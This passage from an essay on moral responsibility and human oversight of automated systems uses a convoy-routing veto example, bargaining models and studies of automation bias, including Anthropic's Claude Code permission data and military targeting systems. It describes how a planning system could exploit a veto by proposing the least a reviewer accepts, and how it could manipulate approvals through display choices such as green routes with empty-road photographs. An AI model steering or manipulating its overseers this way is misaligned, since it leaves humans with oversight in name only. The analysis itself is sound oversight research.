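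Clear rules about when to refuse would also help. Pilots, for instance, have policies on when to override a collision avoidance system, such as when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding his. Pilots with such a policy know what to look for, while an officer told to refuse any route that "seems unsafe" has to work that out herself.

The tracing condition requires only one person with both kinds of understanding, and that person need not be the approver. The manager who tested and bought the planning system might understand it thoroughly and accept that she will answer for where it sends people. The condition would then be met even if the officer understood very little. The officer's veto might still prevent some accidents, but someone would be answerable for the convoy even without it.

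### The moral crumple zone

The tracing condition concerns legitimate blame. An organisation can make an officer expect blame by writing it into her contract, but that doesn't make the blame legitimate.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure she could barely affect, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

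One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public discussion concentrated on these and paid too little attention to how automation had helped produce the situation, partly by leaving pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

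A veto makes this kind of blame easy. Investigators could find the officer's approval in a minute, but they might need months to learn why the system rated the bridge as sound. The power to override can be even worse for her, because the record may show only that she could have stopped the trucks and did not, and not that six other routes were on her screen at the time.

A person can take the blame without being in a crumple zone. If the officer had the inspection report, an hour to read it and a superior who welcomed refusals, she cannot complain that the machine misled her. The case is difficult when she had some ability to prevent the harm but much less than her title suggested.

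Researchers at Delft, including Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, have proposed that a person's responsibility should be proportional to her ability and authority to control the system. The convoy officer's ability depends on her information, skill and time, and her authority depends on whether her refusal is binding. She may have one without the other. A new recruit with full power to refuse cannot recognise a bad bridge, while an experienced engineer may see the crack but have permission only to comment. The organisation should train the recruit and give the engineer a real veto, or else hold them less responsible if the bridge collapses.

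Fischer quotes a principle from Michael Otsuka that supports this conclusion. Otsuka holds that someone is blameworthy for an act only if she could instead have done something for which she would have been entirely blameless. He makes an exception for people whose own earlier wrongdoing left them without such an option. Suppose the officer has two minutes for each route, which is too little to check any of them properly. Approving them anyway endangers the drivers, and refusing them all leaves hospitals without medicine. If both courses really are wrong, she is not to blame for taking one of them, and we should consider whether the person who gave her two minutes is to blame.

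Miller might worry that this makes it too easy for operators to escape the duties that institutions give them. In the case of a warship under mass attack, he holds the operator responsible if she does not override the weapon when she should. This seems right as long as she could have overridden it, but having the duty does not give her the ability. Similarly, if John had been the lifeguard, his laziness would have been worse, but the sharks would still have prevented the rescue.

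Miller's own account includes a fairer way to spread the blame. He suggests that an institution, or a unit within it, could be criminally liable for a harm that its members jointly caused, including by joint omissions. Each member's punishment could depend on their contribution, so commanders would normally be punished more severely than their subordinates. In the convoy case, the people who set the workload and bought the system would be held responsible along with the officer.

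To divide responsibility this way, an organisation has to know what its operators can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend psychological and social research on whether it is reasonable to expect people to supervise as a design requires. They have drivers in mind, but a relief organisation could run a similar test. It could include routes with known faults in an ordinary shift, without sending any trucks, and count how many its trained officers catch. If most of them miss a cracked bridge, the organisation cannot reasonably blame the next officer who misses one.

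An officer who can only accept or refuse the system's proposals may catch every fault in them and still be unable to send the trucks down a safe back road that the system never proposed. She cannot fairly be blamed for that. The people who built the system, and those who limited her to accepting or refusing, are responsible.

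## Which human reasons reach the outcome when the human can only reject

Invented numbers illustrate how much influence a veto gives the convoy officer over which road the trucks take. The officer values each course of action by weighing the medicine delivered against the danger to drivers and villagers. In this example, the planning system's score counts only speed.

| Course of action | Value to the officer | System's score |
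|---|---|---|
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Route A, the main road through a crowded village | 1 | 10 |
| Route B, the safe back road | 8 | 6 |
| Route C, a short cut through a valley known for ambushes | −5 | 12 |

Higher numbers are better, and the two columns use separate scales. We assume for now that the system makes one proposal and that the officer judges it correctly and approves it if it is better than staying put.

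If the officer had no power, the system would send the trucks down route C, and she would get −5. With a veto, her result depends on how the system chooses what to propose. A fixed system always proposes the route it scores highest, which is C. She refuses, the trucks stay in the depot, and she gets 0. An anticipating system predicts that she would refuse C. It would score nothing if she did, so it proposes A, the fastest route she will accept, and she gets 1.

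The veto is worth having because it keeps the trucks out of the valley with either system. But she values the back road at 8, and neither system proposes it.

### Changing the reasons

The tracking condition is about what would happen if the reasons were different, so we have to change the numbers. Suppose the officer hears that a clinic on the back road has run out of antibiotics, and route B is now worth 20 to her. The anticipating system still proposes A, the fixed system still proposes C, and neither outcome changes.

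Suppose instead that the clinic is fully stocked but a market has opened in the village, so the value of route A falls to −1. The anticipating system predicts that she will refuse A and proposes B, so the bad news about the main road raises her result from 1 to 8. The good news about the back road had not improved it. With the fixed system she ends up with 0.

An officer who chose freely would take the back road whether it was worth 8 or 20, but she would take the main road if the back road were worth less than 1. When she has only a veto over an anticipating system, no fact about the back road makes any difference as long as the main road is acceptable. The trucks take the main road whether the back road is worth 20, 8 or −50.

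We can state the anticipating system's task in general terms. If *s*(*x*) is its score for a route and *v*(*x*) is the officer's value, it chooses *x* to

maximise *s*(*x*), subject to *v*(*x*) > *v*(stay).

Her values appear only in the constraint, which depends on whether she prefers a route to staying put, but not on how much she prefers it. The fixed system uses even less of what she knows, because only her answer about the route it ranks highest counts.

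A veto therefore lets the officer act on her reasons against whatever the system proposes. Her reasons for a route it does not propose affect the trucks only by luck or because the system predicts a refusal. Kozlovski describes an appropriate response to reasons as one that considers their overall balance, not just isolated reasons. The officer may weigh her reasons perfectly, but she can communicate only a yes or a no.

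### Take-it-or-leave-it proposals

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied this kind of power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, which analyses local referendums on public spending. A committee or official, whom they call the agenda setter, proposes a budget. If voters reject it, the budget reverts to a level set by law, such as last year's budget or no spending at all. Because only the agenda setter can make proposals, voters cannot hold out for the budget they would like best.

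The setter in their model wants the largest budget the voters will accept. Their example is a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the community. Similarly, the officer can do badly just because the planning system gives speed more weight than she does, even if it was not designed to work against her.

The worse the fallback, the more the setter can get from a single voter. Suppose she would ideally spend $10 million on schools and likes other budgets less the further they are from that figure. If the fallback is $6 million, she will accept anything up to $14 million, which is equally far from her ideal. If the fallback is $2 million, she will accept up to $18 million, and if it is nothing, up to $20 million.

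Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if the setter can raise some taxes without asking them, a result they called seemingly paradoxical. The voter in the example ends up with $20 million of spending if every dollar needs her approval, but $14 million if the district can levy the first $6 million by itself. A stronger veto can leave her worse off because using it would close the schools.

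The fallback matters just as much for the convoy. Suppose the hospital will run out of insulin tonight, and staying in the depot is worth −6 to the officer. She would now accept route C at −5, so the system proposes it, and the trucks enter the valley as they would if she had no veto. But if the hospital keeps a few crates of insulin in reserve, and staying put is worth 2, she will refuse A and the anticipating system has to propose B, which raises her result from 1 to 8.

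This fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's suggestion that designers can improve control by changing a system's surroundings as well as the system. Their example is a separate lane for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The insulin instead makes the officer's refusal more credible, but it too requires no change to the software.

### When the system cannot predict a refusal

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the setter knows what voters want and that there is only one vote. The officer might do better if the system's predictions of her decisions were less certain. Suppose it estimates a 100 per cent chance that she would accept B and a 50 per cent chance that she would accept A. The expected score is then 6 for B and 5 for A, so it proposes B. With these numbers, it proposes A only if it estimates a more than 60 per cent chance that she would accept A.

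*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies this uncertainty in a more general model. Policies lie on a line, with the status quo at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1. The proposer does not know where on the line the vetoer's ideal point lies. He can offer her a menu of policies instead of a single one, and she can choose any policy on it or reject them all.

They find that the proposer sometimes does best to let the vetoer choose any policy between the status quo and his own ideal. This is true, for example, when her ideal point is more likely to lie near the status quo than near his ideal, because insisting on his ideal would then carry a high risk of a veto. When she has this choice, she often gets exactly what she wants, even though he controls the agenda. Under other conditions, he does best to offer only his ideal. He also gives her less choice when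 she is more likely to agree with him, because he has less reason to fear a veto.

A planning system that learns from the officer's answers may therefore serve her worse over time. It learns the least she will accept. It improves by no longer wasting her time with route C, but each time she approves A, it has more evidence that A is good enough and less reason to propose B.

She could respond by refusing A some of the time. If the system expected her to refuse it more than 40 per cent of the time, it would do better to propose B. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) gives a general result along these lines for a principal deciding how to deal with an agent's proposals. For any arrangement that gives the agent no reason to misreport what he knows, the principal can expect some veto arrangement to serve her at least as well. In that veto arrangement, the agent proposes an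 action, and the principal accepts it or keeps the status quo with a probability that may vary with the situation.

This is a serious point in the veto's favour, but it assumes knowledge and an ability to commit that the convoy officer lacks. The principal's best veto arrangement includes a suitable probability of refusal. The officer would have to commit in advance to refusing A, even though refusing it once it is on her screen loses her a point and may deprive patients of their medicine. She would also need to know that something better than A exists. An officer who met both conditions would be doing much more than reacting to a proposal.

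Asking for another route does not always help either. If the system can propose A again, refusing it gains her nothing, and on the last round she will have to accept it or keep the trucks in the depot. If the system must keep proposing and may not repeat a refused route, she can refuse C and A and wait for B. The rules about repeated proposals matter enough that *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 follow-up, partly covers how a setter might exploit a sequence of elections.

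### Menus, amendments and rules made in advance

A menu of routes may not give the officer more control if the anticipating system chooses what goes on it, although Sharkey preferred a list of targets to a single one. Suppose the system offers A and C. She picks A and gets 1, as before. She has more to compare and may feel that she has chosen, but adding C doesn't change where the trucks go. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, the proposer offers generous menus because it is unsure what the vetoer prefers. A system that can predict the officer's answer doesn't have that reason to include B.

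If she can see every route and choose among them, she takes B and gets 8. She needs both the information and the power to choose. If she could see B on the map but could only accept or refuse A, she would probably approve A even though she knew B was better.

The power to amend falls between a veto and a free choice. Suppose routes A and B are the same except for one stretch, where A goes through the village and B goes round it. An officer who can redraw that stretch can turn A into B, which is worth 8 to her. But if the system can also propose a route D, worth 1 to her and 9 to the system, it will propose D instead. D shares no road with B, so she can't turn it into B by redrawing one stretch. How much she can achieve by amending depends on how far she may change the route and which route the system proposes.

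The organisation could also make a rule, before the system runs, that forbids routes through crowded villages and through valleys with recent ambushes. This would exclude A and C, so the system would propose B and the officer would get 8. Whoever wrote the rule would need to know what was wrong with those two kinds of route, but not that the back road existed.

But a rule can go wrong when conditions change. Suppose the back road's bridge cracks overnight and B falls to −5. If the officer has no veto, the system still takes B because it is the fastest route the rule allows. If she has a veto, she can keep the trucks in the depot. The table gives the officer's result for each kind of power, with one value changed at a time. The anticipating system has chosen the menu.

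| Officer's power | Original values | B worth 20 | A worth −1 | B worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Veto, fixed system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, anticipating system | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Menu of two routes | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Choice among all routes | 8 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Rule against A and C, no veto | 8 | 20 | 8 | −5 |
| Rule against A and C, with veto | 8 | 20 | 8 | 0 |

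Free choice is never worse than the alternatives in this example, but only because the officer can judge every route without effort or error. With four hundred routes and ten minutes, she might do better with a good rule and a veto. The numbers also depend on her reasons adding up to a single value for each route, which may not be possible if medicine and danger have no common measure.

### When a veto is enough

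The shortfall disappears if the system's score matches the officer's values. The system then proposes B, she approves it, and she gets 8 without using her veto. An observer who saw her approve every proposal for a year could not tell from those approvals alone whether she had no power over the outcomes or the system was serving her values very well.

The forum post *rubber stamp errors* describes a mistake people can make in this position. A principal has to ratify a plan that is probably close to what she would have chosen herself after looking into the matter. She is afraid of becoming a rubber stamp, so she treats the fact that her agent proposed the plan as evidence against it. If the officer refused B for this reason, she would leave the patients worse off in order to assert her independence.

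But a match on one morning does not establish tracking. Suppose the system still counts only speed, and the back road is the fastest route because the army has closed the others. It proposes B, but would propose A again as soon as the main road reopened.

The relief organisation could test whether the system's proposals track the officer's reasons. *CARE-Drive* (2026) is a framework for testing automated driving systems that use vision-language models, which process images and text together. These models do not expose intermediate steps that engineers could compare with human reasons, so the framework checks whether their decisions respond systematically to reasons that people have stated explicitly. For the convoy, testers could simulate the same morning several times, change the value of one route each time, and record where the trucks go. They would have to include routes the system does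 not propose. If they only made the proposed route worse, the officer would refuse it, and the arrangement would look more responsive than it is.

### Formal and real authority

So far, the example has assumed that the officer has perfect knowledge of any route she sees. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) study a principal who may lack such knowledge. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over their board but often little control over it.

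In their model, an agent looks for projects and recommends one to his principal, who can always overrule him. If she has learned what the projects are worth, she picks the one that is best for her. If she has not, she approves his recommendation, because a project she chose herself might be much worse. Approving is her best option given what she knows, but it gives the agent the real authority.

How much she loses depends on how well their interests match. Let *B* be the principal's profit from her favourite project, and let α be the fraction of *B* she can expect if the agent gets his favourite. She is informed with probability *E*, and he is informed with probability *e*. Leaving aside the cost of her own research, she can expect

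*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose *B* is 8, the principal is informed 25 per cent of the time, the agent is informed 80 per cent of the time, and α is one half. Her choices contribute 2 and his recommendations contribute 2.4, for a total of 4.4. If their interests matched perfectly, α would be 1 and the total would rise to 6.8. An uninformed principal can do well by approving everything if her agent is often informed and his interests closely match hers.

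Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to the agent even if the principal keeps the right to decide, because a principal with too many decisions or too little time cannot inform herself about each. They note that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. The convoy officer is in a similar position if she first thinks about the day's roads when a route appears on her screen.

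They also see a benefit in deferring to the agent, because he works harder at finding projects when he expects the principal to accept them. This is a weaker reason to defer to a planning system, since software does not search less thoroughly after a human rejects its proposals.

The officer has less formal authority than the principal in this model. A principal who learns everything about the projects gets her favourite, worth 8 in the example, while an officer who learns everything about the roads still gets 1 from the anticipating system.

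### Whose reasons have to count

The tracking condition does not require the reasons to be the operator's own, so the officer's values may not be the ones that matter. Suppose the organisation's medical director chose the speed score because vaccines spoil in the heat. Her reasons then influence the deliveries whatever the officer does. However, this is not enough for tracking if the safety of drivers and villagers is also relevant, because the score leaves it out. The officer's veto partly makes up for this, but only by ruling out routes that are worse than leaving the trucks where they are.

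If the director had included safety and given it the right weight, the system would propose the back road, and it would respond if a clinic there ran out of antibiotics. The convoy would then track the relevant reasons without input from the officer. But the control would come from the director and the people who built the score, so the organisation could not credit it to the officer's veto.

A veto also changes whose reasons prevail in a conflict. On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale, the director's policy is further from the action than the officer's decision about today's route, and their sample algorithm gives the more distant reason priority. A veto reverses that priority when the officer rejects a route, because she can stop the trucks whatever the director wants. If she wants the trucks to go elsewhere, however, the director's policy prevails.

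In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reacting to a system's actions cannot supply these more distant reasons. They are concerned with AI agents that carry out long series of actions by themselves. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal is sensible by itself, because the slot is taken or the request came late, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, whom she is committed to mentoring. She would object to this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

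The convoy officer could face the same problem. Route A is worth 1 to her each morning, so she approves it. After a month, the trucks have driven through the same village thirty times, and an armed group has noticed. The danger comes from the repetition, but she never saw a proposal to use the village every day.

Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to set out her purposes, limits and values in a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, and to revise it after inspecting what the agent did. They do not expect the agenda to be complete, since people discover some of what they care about only after seeing something go wrong.

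They also offer an answer to whose reasons count. Many of a person's reasons come with her roles. The research leader has a reason to make time for these students because she is their supervisor, and a reason to keep manuscripts confidential because she belongs to her institution. This responds to Veluwenkamp's worry that a system cannot track one particular person's reasons if everybody has the same moral reasons. Even if a norm ultimately rests on reasons that everyone shares, it enters the agenda through her role, so the system tracks it as hers.

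The reply works best when one person holds the relevant roles, and Baum and colleagues accept that their account covers only such cases. In the convoy, the director's role gives her a reason to deliver vaccines before they spoil, and the officer's role gives her a reason to keep the drivers alive. We can use these roles to identify whose reason each one is, but not to decide which reason should take priority when the fastest road is also the most dangerous.

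The officer's own reasons matter most when she knows something that nobody else in the organisation knows. Suppose a driver tells her at six in the morning that a wedding party will gather in the village on the main road. The director did not know this when she approved the score, and no rule covers weddings. The officer can use her veto to keep the trucks out of the village. But to get them to the hospital by the back road, she needs either a way to enter this information before the system makes its next proposal or the power to choose the road herself.

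## How people behave when they approve or reject machine proposals

An officer who knows about a wedding in a village can keep trucks away from it only if she notices that the machine's proposed route goes through the village. Reviewers make two kinds of mistake. One is automation bias, or checking the machine's proposals too little, which could lead the officer to approve a route over a cracked bridge. The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. She might then reject a safe route and leave medicine in the depot.

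Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, but they had little evidence about soldiers until 2026. Much of the public debate has relied on a simpler measure, the share of proposals that people approve.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose the planning system makes 1,000 proposals and 30 of them are bad. The officer rejects 30 proposals, but only 6 of those are bad.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
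|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals | 946 | 24 | 970 |
| Bad proposals | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

Her approval rate matches the system's accuracy of 97 per cent, but she catches only 20 per cent of the bad proposals. A colleague who rejected exactly the 30 bad ones would have the same approval rate, and so would someone who rejected 30 at random and caught about one bad proposal. The officer does better than chance, but her work reduces the share of bad routes among those the trucks take only from 3 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

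An organisation can measure how many bad proposals a reviewer catches only if it knows which proposals were bad. In ordinary work, it may not find out that a proposal was bad until there is a failure, such as a bridge collapse, and it may never learn that a route the reviewer rejected was safe.

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks permission before it acts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Anthropic takes this to suggest that many users click without reading. That may be so, but Anthropic also thinks most of the commands are safe, and a careful user would approve those too.

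Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the program proposes before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully than commands, since a user usually knows what she wants done but may not know which of a hundred commands to worry about. But the plans may also be wrong more often. Neither the high approval rate for commands nor the high rejection rate for plans shows how well users catch bad proposals.

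### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment that planted known faults. The relief organisation could do the same by planting cracked bridges in an ordinary shift. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused.

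Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89.0 per cent. The check missed 116, and the testers had caught only 6 of those. If people had reviewed everything the check let through and caught only the same 6, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the check would block, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless.

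Still, 13.6 per cent is very low for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. The testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Repetition may have worn down their attention, or the testers who clicked fastest may have reached their fiftieth request soonest, in which case the two figures come partly from different people.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and the two groups of sessions may have involved different users and tasks.

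Many users had already given up part of their veto. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent had at some point bypassed the permission requests or told the program to stop asking about a type of command. They may still have been paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises another of the company's studies, which found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often when something seems unusual. Their control is then closer to an override than to required approval. These users could supervise better while approving fewer actions individually, provided that they interrupt at the right moments and before any damage is done.

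### Does it matter who is checking?

People who have no reason to care about an answer may not check it carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments with systems that explain their output. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them to do things like judge whether a criminal would reoffend. These participants had no stake in the answer and earned more by working fast. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found none.

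This gives some hope for the convoy officer, who knows the drivers. But having a stake in the answer does not help her if she cannot do the task, as a large experiment on security decisions illustrates.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer each time. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an answer, and the participant could change theirs. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

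Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Some of those changes corrected mistakes, so the figure is not a rate of automation bias. Participants also did little better than chance in the five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing between two options would get 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has little reason to stick to her answer when an adviser disagrees. If the officer knows no more about bridges than the participants knew about aircraft, she might reasonably defer to the planning system, but her veto would not protect anyone from its mistakes.

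Three years later, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reported the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent.

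These low figures need the same care as an approval rate, because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For rounds where it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets had also averaged 77 per cent in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians, but they still did better when the researchers took practice scores into account.

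Kahn and colleagues found algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, but their conclusion that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice is doubtful. They counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials suggests that they included rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept hers would then count as averse to the AI. The researchers say that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

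The experiment also tests only one way of failing to check. Kahn and colleagues could measure whether a machine's wrong answers misled people, but not whether its failure to give a warning did. The officer faces this second problem when the system shows a route without a warning and she takes this to mean that nobody has reported a problem with the bridge.

### Targets in Gaza and Iran

Press accounts in 2024 suggested that soldiers who could veto targets recommended by Lavender, an Israeli system that searches large databases of suspected combatants, barely used that power. According to a research paper's summary of these accounts, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign. Human operators had to approve each target before a strike, but many reportedly came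 to trust the system so much that they took as little as 20 seconds to do so.

Only a military commander can make the final decision to use force under the Israeli army's rules, and this did not change when the army adopted AI tools. But the rule does not determine how carefully commanders decide. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of checks lasting seconds probably incorrect. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under its rules of engagement.

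If they are right, the problem was not necessarily automation bias. An operator who approves a doubtful target because her orders allow that much doubt may understand the system's limits well. Her superiors have decided how many mistakes they will tolerate, and paying closer attention would not change the standard she has to apply.

The length of a check is also limited evidence of its quality. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm work that other analysts had spent two days on, but far too little if nobody else had looked at the target. The length is, however, evidence about staffing. Checking 37,000 targets takes about 206 hours of work at twenty seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A hundred people working ten hours a day could do the half-hour checks in less than three weeks. An army that says it has no time for them has decided to attack faster or to assign fewer people.

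In 2026, US Central Command used a similar system, the Maven Smart System, extensively in the war against Iran, according to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite. Maven combines data and helps identify targets, and it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. In earlier use by a US Army corps, twenty people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure speed and output, so they don't show that the remaining people check badly, but far fewer people are left who might notice a mistake.

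The best direct evidence on how soldiers respond to machine proposals comes from an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, published in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The researchers built a close replica of a system used in targeting and asked participants to decide on strikes. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), an essay by one of the researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, reports that they found no automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, and the gap was larger when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

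Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. A reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the soldiers behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. An experiment also lacks the anger and exhaustion of a war. But the result is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will defer to a machine when lives are at stake.

The soldiers trusted the system less than they trusted a human officer, but this is weaker evidence that their veto works, because they might have trusted both too much. Someone who approves 80 per cent of the bad targets proposed by a machine and 90 per cent of those proposed by a colleague shows algorithm aversion by this comparison, while still approving most of the bad targets.

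Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets. He contrasts a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets a year with a system that could find fifty a day. Armies have often held back partly because they could not attack everything the law allowed, and such a system removes that limit. Even an operator who correctly rejects every unlawful target could then approve far more destruction than before.

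### How a proposal changes the judgement meant to check it

An officer who looks at a proposed route hasn't first formed a view of her own, and seeing the route may affect what she thinks a good one looks like. Researchers can measure part of this effect by asking for her judgement before and after she sees the machine's answer.

In the aircraft experiments, the advice clearly influenced people even after they had committed to an answer. Horowitz and Kahn also found that its influence varied with what people knew about AI. Their model predicts that, when the adviser was an AI, participants with the least background in AI would change their answers 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaks at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and falls to 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But they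 didn't test the effect of teaching people about AI, so the results do not prove that a short course would make a sceptical officer more gullible.

In both experiments, everyone answered before seeing the advice. The convoy officer usually sees the system's route before she has planned one herself, so she has no earlier answer to defend. The proposal may influence her more than the advice influenced the cadets, but neither study tested this, because neither included a group that saw the advice before answering. If she approves a route through the village, her records also do not show whether she would have avoided the village had she planned the route herself.

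A before-and-after comparison is also limited to the question the researchers ask. If they ask whether an aircraft is friendly, it can show that someone changed her mind about that, but not that, after a year of sorting aircraft into friends and enemies, she no longer considers whether to shoot.

### Schwarz on technology and moral reasoning

*Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, by Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, is about that slower kind of influence. Schwarz thinks that technology shapes people's purposes and how they reason about them, as well as serving purposes they already have. She therefore rejects the view that it is a neutral tool. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an earlier version of her argument on a blog of the International Committee of the Red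 Cross, gives the example of a smartphone. People carry it to make calls, as they would use a landline, but it changes what they pay attention to and what they expect of one another.

Schwarz argues that a person who supervises a targeting system becomes one element of that system, and that three kinds of limits then narrow the person's moral reasoning. The cognitive limits are largely the ones Sharkey described, but Schwarz adds that people readily treat a computer as an expert and that operators may struggle to learn how the system behaves because engineers keep updating it. If the convoy officer learned in March that the planning system underestimates flood damage, a software update in May could make that belief wrong by June.

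The epistemic limits concern what the officer can know. A system that works on data leaves out whatever nobody has turned into data. It may handle chairs and birds well but friendship and enmity badly. The officer sees the results and may not realise that anything is missing. Schwarz contrasts this with taking an order from a human commander, whose training, preferences and prejudices a subordinate often knows. If the commander's orders put one group at a disadvantage, she may recognise this and object. She would find it much harder to recognise the same bias in a system whose workings she cannot see.

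The temporal limits come partly from having too few seconds to decide. Schwarz also argues that a system creates its own sense of urgency by predicting what will happen and recommending a response. A target on the screen looks like something to act on, and moral reflection starts to feel like a delay.

Schwarz's argument applies to lists as well as to single proposals. She describes ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that aims to find and engage targets three times as fast as people can by hand. The system gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. Sharkey might accept this if the operator really deliberated about the list. Schwarz objects to making killing a choice among machine recommendations, because people who make such choices may gradually lose the ability to think about killing in any other way.

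Schwarz writes that the mismatch between humans and AI produces outcomes "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions". "Invariably" is hard to reconcile with the Israeli soldiers who trusted human officers more than the system. But most of her argument still stands, because it concerns how military systems shape people's thinking rather than whether people say yes too often. The soldiers in both groups had to decide whether to approve a strike. If military systems had already taught them to think of a neighbourhood as a set of possible strikes, both groups would have shared that habit, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

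A different experiment could test whether working with a planning system changes what officers count as a reason. Researchers could give the same map to officers who had used the system for a year and officers who had not, and ask each to plan a route by hand. If the experienced users mentioned bridges and distances as often as the others but rarely mentioned weddings or funerals, the system would probably have caused the difference.

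Another fair objection is that every method of planning shapes how people think. An officer trained on paper maps may overlook whatever mapmakers leave off them, and a military staff teaches its commander to think in terms of courses of action, yet we don't usually conclude that commanders have lost their moral agency. Schwarz could reply that a map doesn't update itself, rank the roads or put the reader under time pressure. These differences make the danger greater with AI, but only in degree. She says only that she doubts whether humans can keep enough control for a morally meaningful decision, and she still thinks the demand for human control is useful in law.

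### When does influence become manipulation?

Schwarz adopts Fischer and Ravizza's condition that the mechanism by which a person decides must be her own. Schwarz thinks this rules out duress and undue influence. It is hard to say which influence is undue, though, because an officer would be useless if nothing on her screen could influence her.

One sign of acceptable influence is that it varies with facts that ought to matter. In the aircraft experiment, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. Cadets sensibly gave the tested advisers more weight, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 4.6 per cent for advisers in training. The matched civilians changed theirs about equally often, in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of cases. Nobody manipulated the civilians, but their changes had little to do with how far the adviser deserved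 their trust.

Manipulation also seems to require that the influence bypass a person's judgement. Suppose the planning system learns from the officer's approvals to display routes in green with a photograph of an empty road, because she accepts more of them that way. Nobody at the supplier intended this, but the photograph still leads her to approve routes for a reason unrelated to their safety, and it works because she doesn't notice its effect on her.

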